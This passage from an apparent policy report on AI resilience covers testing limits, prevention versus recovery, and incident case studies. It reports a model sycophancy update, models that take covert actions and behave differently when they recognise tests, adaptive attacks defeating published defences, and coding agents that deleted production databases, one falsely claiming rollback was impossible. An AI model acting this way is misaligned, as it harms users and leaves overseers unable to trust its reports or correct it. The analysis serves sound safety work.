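The trials must also be independent. If testers write 50 scenarios and word each one 20 ways, they have 1,000 trials. But if all 20 versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 50 independent results, and the bound rises to 5.8 per cent, or 58,000 failures a day.

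More important, the trials must resemble real use. If 1 per cent of real requests are in a language the testers left out, and the system fails on half of them, it will fail 5,000 times a day. That is well above the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. Running more trials in the tested languages would lower the bound without preventing any of these failures.

Repairs can also invalidate the bound. If a developer finds four failures, fixes them and reruns the same 1,000 trials, a perfect score shows mainly that the four repairs worked. The developer needs new trials to estimate the failure rate of the repaired system. It is worse to change the test and leave much of the weakness in place, as SVB's managers did.

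A failure count also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. Three thousand wrong answers about opening hours do far less harm than three thousand payments to the wrong people.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation above treats failures as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker searches for them. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. A tester who tries 1,000 requests at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. An attacker who can make 50,000 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then use it again or pass it on. For misuse, the average failure rate therefore matters less than the effort needed to find a reliable way past the safeguard.

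Developers try to reproduce this pressure through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The result depends on whether the red team adapts its attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

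The designers' results could be accurate but misleading, because they came mainly from attacks developed without the new defence in mind. The bank tests had the same gap, since their scenarios left out the threat that mattered. An ordinary user should be expected to succeed less than 90 per cent of the time, because an adaptive attacker makes many attempts at each target. A company that runs its own model can also limit attempts, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model.

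The study suggests that when few attacks from a fixed list succeed, this is weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker. Red-teaming reports should therefore state how much time, skill and knowledge of the defence the attackers had.

### Models that recognise a test

Adaptive attacks mainly undermine the premise that the scenarios cover the real threats. The premise that a system behaves in use as it did under test can fail if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

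A model can behave differently under test than in use even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Test prompts often have features that ordinary requests lack, such as an invented company or an easy opportunity to misbehave, and these features may affect the model's output.

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. Across a range of test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

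The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers varied how strongly the reasoning suggested a test. The more strongly it did, the fewer covert actions the models took. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests, and the rate of covert actions in real use could be higher than 0.4 per cent. The experiment does not show how much higher, or that the training failed.

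More trials of the same kind would not show how the model behaves in real use. A model might never misbehave when a prompt looks like a test, but misbehave 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If every test prompt looks like a test, three million trials would produce no failures and put an upper bound of one in a million on the estimated failure rate. The model would still misbehave about 20,000 times in a million real uses. Testers can narrow the gap between test results and real use by building trials from real requests and by checking samples of the model's work after release, although the later checks will find some failures only after they have happened.

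### Systems that are robust yet fragile

Even if testers could find scenarios that matched today's threats exactly, preparing a system for them could still make it more vulnerable to other threats. Jean Carlson and John Doyle, whose work Woods used in his argument about resilience, described such systems as "robust yet fragile".

One of their models, published in 1999, is a forest on a grid. Sparks fall more often in some parts of the grid than in others, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Firebreaks stop fires but take up land that could grow timber. A planter who knows where sparks usually fall gets the most timber by putting many firebreaks there and leaving large unbroken stands elsewhere. This forest yields far more timber than a randomly planted one, and most of its fires are small. But if the sparks begin to fall somewhere else, a single one can burn a very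 large stand.

The same thing can happen with repair staff. Suppose a company has 20 engineers to handle two kinds of outage, A and B, and forecasts that nine in ten will be A. Either kind would take one engineer 200 days to repair. With ten engineers on each kind, every outage lasts 20 days. Moving five engineers from B to A shortens A outages to about 13 days and lengthens B outages to 40, which lowers the average to 16 days. That is the best possible division if the forecast is right. If nine in ten outages turn out to be B instead, the average rises to about 37 days, nearly twice the 20 days under the even split.

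A pass mark can make this worse. If the test includes only outages of kind A, the company scores best by moving all 20 engineers to A, which leaves nobody to repair B. Publishing scenarios in advance makes such tuning easier. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its stress-test scenarios for comment, which would let outsiders point out unrealistic assumptions but could also give banks more time to arrange their assets to suit the scenarios.

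This trade-off arises in the example because the number of engineers is fixed and each can repair only one kind of outage. Not every improvement involves it, since hiring more engineers, or training them all to repair both kinds, would help whichever forecast proved right. The argument therefore applies to tuning to a narrow set of scenarios, and much less to testing that leads an organisation to build resources it can use in many situations.

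### Reserves, weaknesses and recovery

The American stress test of 2009 is the best answer to the doubts above. Supervisors said that their scenarios were not forecasts and that the economy was virtually certain not to follow either one exactly. The extra capital the test required was still useful, because common equity absorbs a loss whatever its cause. AI operators have similar reserves in spare computing capacity, staff who can take over a system's work, and money set aside to compensate customers. A reserve also has to be of the right kind, because a company can have capital and still run short of cash, as Dexia did.

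Tests can also reveal weaknesses early enough to fix them, but this only helps if somebody is required to act. The firms in the 2009 test had a deadline. SVB had no such deadline when its internal tests revealed a shortfall about eight months before it failed. The bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational", although the Federal Reserve later concluded that it broke a liquidity rule and should have led to a demand for immediate action. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

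Finally, people can test recovery itself. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility in 2022, and it did not have the collateral or procedures in place when it needed the money. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. The operator of an AI system can run an equivalent test by breaking something on purpose and timing the repair. The operator can also include everyone who depends on the service, or have outside auditors watch.

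Recovery drills rely less on predicting the cause of a failure. A drill in which a bank moves its customers from an AI assistant to telephone staff prepares it for a cyberattack, a faulty update, the loss of a supplier and some shocks that nobody has thought of.

But organisations run far fewer drills than automated trials. After twenty successful drills in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next attempt fails is still about 14 per cent, even if real emergencies resemble the drills. They often don't, because staff usually know a drill is coming. If staff are told at the start what has broken, the drill also leaves out the search for the cause, which took up most of the ChatGPT outage of April 2024.

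## The argument for planning to recover, and where it fails

Recovery drills can prepare an organisation for failures whose causes nobody predicted. Several writers argue more broadly that societies should invest in recovery. They reason that nobody can foresee every failure of a complex technology, so nobody can prevent them all one by one, but general resources such as money, skilled staff and spare capacity help against many kinds of shock, including new ones. They add that the main alternative, restricting access to AI, is expensive and that people tend to get access anyway.

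Even if every step of the argument is right, it does not settle how much to spend on recovery and how much on prevention. Each step also faces serious objections, some from the people who first made the argument.

### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are. These systems are complex, meaning that failures in separate parts can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee. In Perrow's example, two failures together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. The operators can't work out what is happening, and a second alarm installed afterwards may only create more unexpected combinations. The systems are also tightly coupled: processes run fast, nobody can isolate a failed part, and there is no other way to keep the work going. A university is complex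 but loosely coupled. Its failures rarely spread, because people have time to spare and other ways of getting things done.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper by Jackson (2026) for the research organisation RAND, extends Perrow's argument to AI. Companies are adding agents that act very fast to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. Jackson also thinks that AI accidents may require fewer coincidences than accidents in the machines Perrow studied, because a single agent following instructions that seemed clear can cause failures elsewhere. He concludes that people should assume "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents".

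Many of the incidents Jackson lists were not accidents of Perrow's kind, though. In some, agents wiped companies' codebases or leaked sensitive information. An engineer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete a codebase might do so, and can withhold that permission. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that he cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, so ordinary prevention can still do a lot.

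Perrow's reasoning also counts against planning to recover. He wrote that in a complex and tightly coupled system, recovery from the first disturbance "is not possible", at least for some time, and that operators may make things worse because they don't yet know what the problem is. If so, operators are least able to recover in the systems where accidents are hardest to foresee.

The best reply is that people can loosen the coupling in advance. An agent that manages supplies might order thousands of a part when the company needed one, but a cap on orders per hour would block most of those orders whatever caused the mistake. Jackson also recommends equipping data centres to shut down one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else, and keeping manual ways of running infrastructure. These measures cost money and reduce efficiency somewhat. They have to be in place before the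 accident, so Perrow's argument supports building in slack more than repair afterwards.

### Resources that help against many shocks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for general resources in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, or coping with harms after they occur. His meaning of resilience is narrower than the one used here. He had already drawn the contrast in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote in 1979, days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

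According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more resources that can serve many purposes, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and the capacity to organise. Possible harms vastly outnumber those that have occurred, so a society that tries to guard against all of them will use up the resources it needs to recover from one it didn't foresee.

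In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky applied this to energy. A country with several sources of power can respond no matter which one fails. He favoured developing solar energy, but noted that a change in climate might undermine it. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of *Searching for Safety* and four other books, describes a harsher part of the theory. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If firms never face danger, the economy cannot adapt when conditions change.

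Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is better than resilience when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In his letter, he proposed guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and warned that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response".

Short doubted Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky observed that society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, and inferred that the safety benefits of new things outweigh their dangers. But many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered, and public health improved partly because governments monitored it closely. Therefore, some of the safety that Wildavsky credited to trial and error came from anticipation.

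Trial and error also requires time to learn from one error before the next arrives. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road safety as a success. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But by then cars had been common for decades, and deaths had risen for much of that time. AI may change too quickly for the same approach. If the technology changes every six months, an agency that takes two years to investigate an accident and rewrite its rules will be regulating systems that are four generations old.

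Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reply that organisations have been slow to adopt AI for tasks where mistakes are serious. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The reply is weaker for misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They recall that 15-year-olds on the early internet could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up.

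The objection about speed is strongest against rules and repairs that depend on understanding a particular system, and weaker against general resources. For example, telephone staff can take over from a bank's AI assistant whichever generation of model has failed, provided the bank still employs them.

### Whether restricting access works

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on computer chips, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. They expect some people to get around these limits, because the methods for building capable models are widely known, the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule.

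Their later essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the enriched uranium a bomb needs is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that the models the public can obtain are at most a few months behind the most capable ones.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. If only a few companies may supply AI, a flaw in one model can expose every application built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers can study the models closely, and defenders may lose a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem of misuse either, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write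 a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money).

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where an attack would land. Against phishing, these are email filters, browser protections and staff training. Against biological weapons, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences mostly stop an attack from succeeding, so in this report's terms they are prevention outside the AI model, not recovery. If some misuse does get past restrictions on AI, that is a reason to protect the likely targets, and only partly a reason to prepare to repair them.

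A restriction may be worth having even if some people get around it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them arrive eventually, because protective ones can come before the dangers they protect against. He thinks it can help to "buy a little time". Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. So the dispute is about how long the delay (the adaptation buffer) lasts and whether anyone uses it well.

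They also warn that a society relying on restriction will suffer more when the restriction eventually fails. That follows only if restriction replaces preparation, and a government could do both. They explain that governments have done so little about resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can impose some restrictions alone. Those obstacles are also a problem for their own proposal. The fair comparison is therefore between imperfect restrictions and incomplete preparation, and preparation is not automatically better.

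### Benefits net of incidents

Jackson gives a different reason to invest in resilience. Governments often treat AI as a race to build the most advanced systems, but he argues that the winner will receive the benefits gradually, over many years, and will face accidents and misuse throughout. A country should therefore maximise the benefit left after subtracting the costs of these incidents. In his charts, a country that adopts advanced AI late, but has incident costs 5 per cent lower than the leader's, eventually overtakes the leader.

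How soon a later adopter overtakes an earlier one depends heavily on the size of those costs. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year, and incidents cost the leader 95 a year. The second country starts five years later and loses 5 per cent less to incidents, or 90.25. The leader gains 5 a year and the follower 9.75, so the follower's total overtakes the leader's about ten years after the leader began. If incidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the follower loses 19, the two gain 80 and 81, and the follower catches up 405 years after the leader began.

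A small advantage in handling incidents is therefore decisive only if incidents cancel out nearly all the benefit. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when incidents do little harm, and he describes those seen so far as relatively modest. His case is strongest when resilience is treated as insurance against much greater harm.

The net-benefit argument does not favour recovery over prevention, because avoiding a loss of 10 is worth as much as recovering 10 after an incident. His recommendations include plenty of prevention, such as stronger cybersecurity and tighter limits on agents, and he says that setting aside purely preventive approaches "should not be read as an argument against prevention". The most serious objections concern two other matters he sets aside, the most extreme scenarios and the question of who gains and who loses within a country.

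### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a drawn ball back.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. The materials would be everywhere, so governments could not withdraw them in time. The threat of punishment would deter most people, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

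Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

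A society might rebuild after such an event, but it could not bring back the dead, and another bomb could follow at any time. Bostrom therefore looks for ways to stop every attack. He argues that a general solution would require far stronger global governance and enough surveillance to catch anyone preparing mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with a computer continuously checking the recordings. This system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

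If such technologies are possible, recovery cannot be the whole answer, but the argument does not show that they are possible. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he adds that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

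The proposed remedy could also be irreversible. A government that can stop anyone from preparing an attack can probably stop anyone from organising to remove it. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger policing and global governance have very serious potential downsides, but deliberately leaves them out of his paper. A full comparison would have to weigh the chance of permanent tyranny against the chance of a black ball.

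Biological weapons are the usual candidate for an AI-related black ball. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on all of these. As long as the materials, equipment and skill remain hard to acquire, AI does not make a biological weapon as easy to build as Bostrom's hypothetical bomb of glass, metal and a battery. If AI or cheaper equipment removed that difficulty, the reply would no longer hold, and preparing to recover would prevent few of the deaths.

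### A simple model of prevention and recovery

How much irreversible harm weakens the case for recovery depends on how large a share of the damage it makes up. Let p be the probability that a shock occurs in a given year and D the damage it does. Let u be the irreversible share of that damage, and r the share of the rest that recovery averts. Then:

expected yearly loss = pD[u + (1 − u)(1 − r)]

The first term in the brackets is the damage that nobody can undo, and the second is the damage that people could have undone but didn't.

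Suppose p is 0.1 and D is 100, so without recovery the expected loss is 10 a year. A recovery programme raises r from 0 to 0.8. If a tenth of the damage is irreversible, the programme cuts the loss to 10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 2.8. If nine tenths is irreversible, it cuts the loss only to 10 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 9.2. A prevention programme that halves p cuts the loss to 5 in both cases.

| Irreversible share (u) | Neither programme | Recovery only | Prevention only | Both |
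|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.375 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 5 | 4.6 |

If the two programmes cost the same, recovery is better when u is below 0.375, and prevention is better when u is above it. Rewriting the formula as pD[1 − r(1 − u)] shows that recovery removes a fraction r(1 − u) of the expected loss, so prevention is better if it cuts p by more than that fraction. When u is 0.9, cutting p by 8 per cent reduces the expected loss as much as the recovery programme does, and even perfect recovery would leave an expected loss of 9.

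The value of u depends on what counts as damage. After a cyberattack on a hospital, engineers may restore every computer within a week, but the patients who died in the meantime can't be brought back. So u is close to zero if damage is measured in computer hours, and close to one if it is measured in lives.

The model treats all four quantities as known, although the argument for recovery began with shocks that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI policy because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The formula is still useful for finding which assumption a disagreement comes from. Two people who disagree about p by a factor of ten will still agree on which programme is better if they accept the same u and the same effects.

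Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single shock could kill everyone. If such a shock has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through ten years is 35 per cent. Halving the yearly probability raises that to 60 per cent, but planning to recover does not change it.

Wildavsky would object to different omissions. People who recover from a small shock may learn how to prevent a larger one, so spending on recovery now could lower p later. Prevention may also mean giving up a useful technology, and the formula leaves out the benefits lost. Finally, the model assumes that p, u and r don't affect one another, that recovery works as well after the tenth shock of the year as after the first, and that it doesn't matter who bears the loss.

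### Who pays, and who takes care

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience, unlike restrictions on what companies may release, "does not impose costs on AI companies". But somebody has to pay for better defences, and their examples of places that need them are schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. If a company profits from a product while the public pays to withstand its failures, the cost has shifted to people who may have had no say in the release.

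This can also lead to the wrong choice between prevention and recovery. Suppose a developer could halve p at a cost of 2 a year. In the example above this would save the public 5, but a developer that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to do it. The public then has to buy a recovery programme, even if prevention would have been cheaper.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions burden companies for crimes that other people commit, and deprive the public of useful tools. This is a fair point about misuse but a weaker one about malfunctions, where the company's own product has failed. It also leaves open who should pay for the defences. A government could organise recovery and charge developers for it through a levy, or make them liable for damage. Jackson recommends clear rules on liability and insurance for this reason, but warns that very large incidents could exceed what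 private insurers can cover. Liability also requires tracing the harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this is fairly easy after a transport accident and extremely hard for the harms of social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

The next problem is what economists call moral hazard: people take less care when they expect someone else to bear the cost of a failure. A company that expects the government to restore its service and compensate its customers may spend less on testing. In the model, this effect is more dangerous when recovery achieves less. With u at 0.1, recovery cuts the loss from 10 to 2.8, so p would have to rise from 10 to about 36 per cent a year before the programme did more harm than good. With u at 0.9, p would only have to rise to 10.9 per cent.

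Wildavsky was aware of this problem. Short notes that Wildavsky used the rule of sacrifice to argue against the state saving large firms from failure. Under that rule, one way to limit the problem would be to restore the service that people depend on without rescuing the owners of the company that broke it. But that is hard when no other company can run the service.

Companies may also underinvest because they expect others' failures to harm them anyway. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that firms in connected industries would not protect themselves if less careful firms could still pass damage on to them. Jackson expects the same problem with AI, and suggests that firms or governments coordinate their investments.

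### What recovery restores

Wildavsky's theory is about total gains and harms. Short criticizes it for paying little attention to who gains and who is harmed, and argues that vague promises of future safety are unlikely to reassure people who may suffer from other people's errors. The rule of sacrifice sounds reasonable when the parts that fail are firms with limited liability, but much less so when they are workers who lose their jobs or patients who receive the wrong treatment.

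Recovery can also restore a system that treats people unjustly. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt a definition from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, in which a resilient system survives shocks while "retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that wrongly rejects many claims from one group of applicants. An attack disables it, and engineers restore it within an hour. Judged by recovery time, this is a success, but the system goes back to wrongly rejecting many of that group's claims.

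Defining recovery as a return to an acceptable level, not necessarily to the earlier state, partly answers the objection. The office could then use the failure to fix the system. But engineers in an emergency will usually restore whatever version they saved, because it is quick and they know it works. If the office wants something better, it has to decide beforehand what counts as acceptable, and it should involve the people whose claims the system rejected.

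Some harms build up slowly, with no moment of failure at which a recovery plan would begin. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slow harms that AI may cause, such as growing inequality, entrenched discrimination and a weaker free press, far more important than catastrophes caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals. They count protecting democratic institutions as part of "societal resilience", but much of that work is political reform, and calling it recovery would hide how much people disagree about it.

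### Defence in depth on a limited budget

Most of the writers discussed here support a mixture of prevention and recovery. Security engineers usually call this defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not lead straight to harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares it to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. The paper applies the idea to phishing attacks written by AI. Laws and monitoring discourage people from sending the messages, spam filters stop many of those still sent, and compensation covers some of the victims' losses.

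Layers multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent. If the same cause always disables both, they fail together one time in ten, and the second layer adds nothing. Short criticizes Wildavsky's trust in backups on these grounds. An AI system that both screens incoming attacks and manages recovery from them would have the same weakness.

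Extending the model shows how to divide a limited budget between prevention and recovery, which the principle of defence in depth alone does not. Suppose an organisation can buy 20 units of protection. Each unit of prevention cuts p by 10 per cent of its current value, and each unit of recovery cuts the remaining reversible damage by 20 per cent. Recovery is the better purchase as long as reversible damage makes up more than half of the remaining expected loss, and prevention is the better purchase after that.

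If u is 0.1, the organisation should buy ten units of each. This cuts the expected loss from 10 to about 0.7, compared with 1.1 if it spends everything on recovery and 1.2 if it spends everything on prevention. If u is 0.9, reversible damage is only a tenth of the total from the start, so the whole budget should go to prevention. That leaves a loss of 1.2, while an even split leaves 3.2. Someone who divides the money equally in the name of balance would then suffer more than twice the loss. (The exact figures depend on the assumed effects, but the comparison between reversible and irreversible damage does not.)

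Some conflicts would remain however much funding was available. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, to help whatever happens with AI, but they recognise that some have conflicting effects. Releasing open-weight models, for example, spreads defensive tools and reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but it could also make a dangerously capable AI impossible to control.

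They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That is sensible advice for policies a government can reverse, such as subsidies for smaller suppliers. It works less well for open-weight models. Nobody can recall one after its release, so the decision to release it has to meet the stricter standard for irreversible harm.

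## How an AI system is stopped, rolled back and repaired

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, but it can cut off access to a model that customers reach only over the internet. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent the model a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 6.59 pm Pacific time on 12 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after it had trained a new safeguard and the government had lifted its order.

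Cutting off the model took less than a day, but restoring it took 19 days. Recovery is harder when a faulty system has already made changes, because withdrawing the system doesn't undo them.

### From detection to return to service

Suppose a bank's AI assistant can issue small refunds, and an update makes it send some to the wrong customers. First, a monitor, a member of staff or a customer detects the problem. The bank then contains the damage, for example by turning off refunds while the assistant goes on answering questions. Next, it rolls the assistant back to the version that worked before the update. Repair includes fixing the fault, recovering the money and correcting the accounts. The bank then returns the assistant to full service, preferably in stages.

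Staff can contain a fault and roll back before they know its cause, but only if they have prepared for it. This can save hours, because finding the cause can take up most of an outage, as it did when ChatGPT went down in April 2024.

They can prepare by releasing each update to a small share of users first, a practice that RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists as canary releasing. If the bank gives the update to 1 per cent of its million customers and withdraws it after a day, the other 99 per cent are never exposed to the fault. A rare fault may not show up in a small group, though. If the update misdirects a refund for one customer in 10,000 each day, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 customers in the first group will be affected on the first day. The bank should therefore widen the release in steps and keep checking for faults.

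An automatic cut-off stops a function when a measurement crosses a limit, such as 50 refunds an hour. It works within seconds and at night, but a cut-off set at 50 would not react to 20 refunds an hour going to the wrong people. Limited permissions, such as letting an agent read a database but not delete from it, reduce the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. To roll a system back, engineers need a saved copy of everything that shapes its behaviour, including its standing instructions, filters and settings, because restoring the old model with the new instructions might reproduce the fault.

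### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and partly relies on AI to spot attacks. The update that failed was a file of detection rules, not an AI model, but the failure shows what can happen when one supplier changes software on millions of machines at once.

CrowdStrike released a file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than eight million Windows computers began crashing and restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file and told customers in its *Technical Details* that computers not already affected were not at risk.

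The withdrawal helped much less with computers that were already crashing, because a machine that fails as it starts cannot reliably download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online by the afternoon of 24 July, and about 99 per cent by the afternoon of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July was probably well above 3 per cent.

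CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between rules written for 21 pieces of information and a program on each computer that supplied only 20. Testers had used rules that accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read the missing item. The rules passed a stress test, and the first several updates of this kind worked. On 19 July a new rule checked the 21st item, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, which it had not done before, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

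CrowdStrike withdrew the file that triggered the crashes, but the flaw had been in its program since February and was still there. Computers that went back to the earlier file would still crash if a later file checked the 21st item. CrowdStrike blocked such files, wrote a correction on 25 July and planned to offer it for all affected versions by 9 August, three weeks after the outage.

An older version can have its own faults, and it may lack fixes that engineers have made since. A bank that goes back to last month's AI model may lose a safeguard it added last week, just when attackers have learned about the weakness it covered.

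### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

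OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The user trial did not reveal the problem because OpenAI judged it partly by whether users approved, and people often approve of flattery. None of the tests required before release measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

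The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI rolled back the faulty update about four days after it reached all users, but there is no comparable figure for how long its effects lasted. If someone had quarrelled with a relative with ChatGPT's encouragement, restoring the old model did not mend the quarrel.

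### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. On 18 July 2025 one of them, the software investor Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent had deleted his production database, the one holding live data, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent's messages then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote the same day, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. (Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually.)

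Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a loss that lasted less than a day might have become permanent. Operators should use drills and records to find out what they can restore, rather than rely on the agent that did the damage.

The following weekend, Replit's engineers began separating development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on new code could no longer reach live data. The company also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

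Lemkin was lucky that the saved copy was intact. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent has no permission to delete it. In April 2026, another coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Kamel (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* that the agent had a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment and tried to fix it alone. One command to the company's cloud provider deleted everything because the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The outage lasted around 30 hours. Staff found a backup that was months old and rebuilt later records from payment histories and emails, but Kamel writes that some recent data was permanently lost.

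### Experiments on rollback in AI agents

To roll back an agent, engineers have to restore its environment, such as the files it was editing, and also its context, the running record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each step. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves both at every step. When an agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context and adds the note. (*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar tool.)

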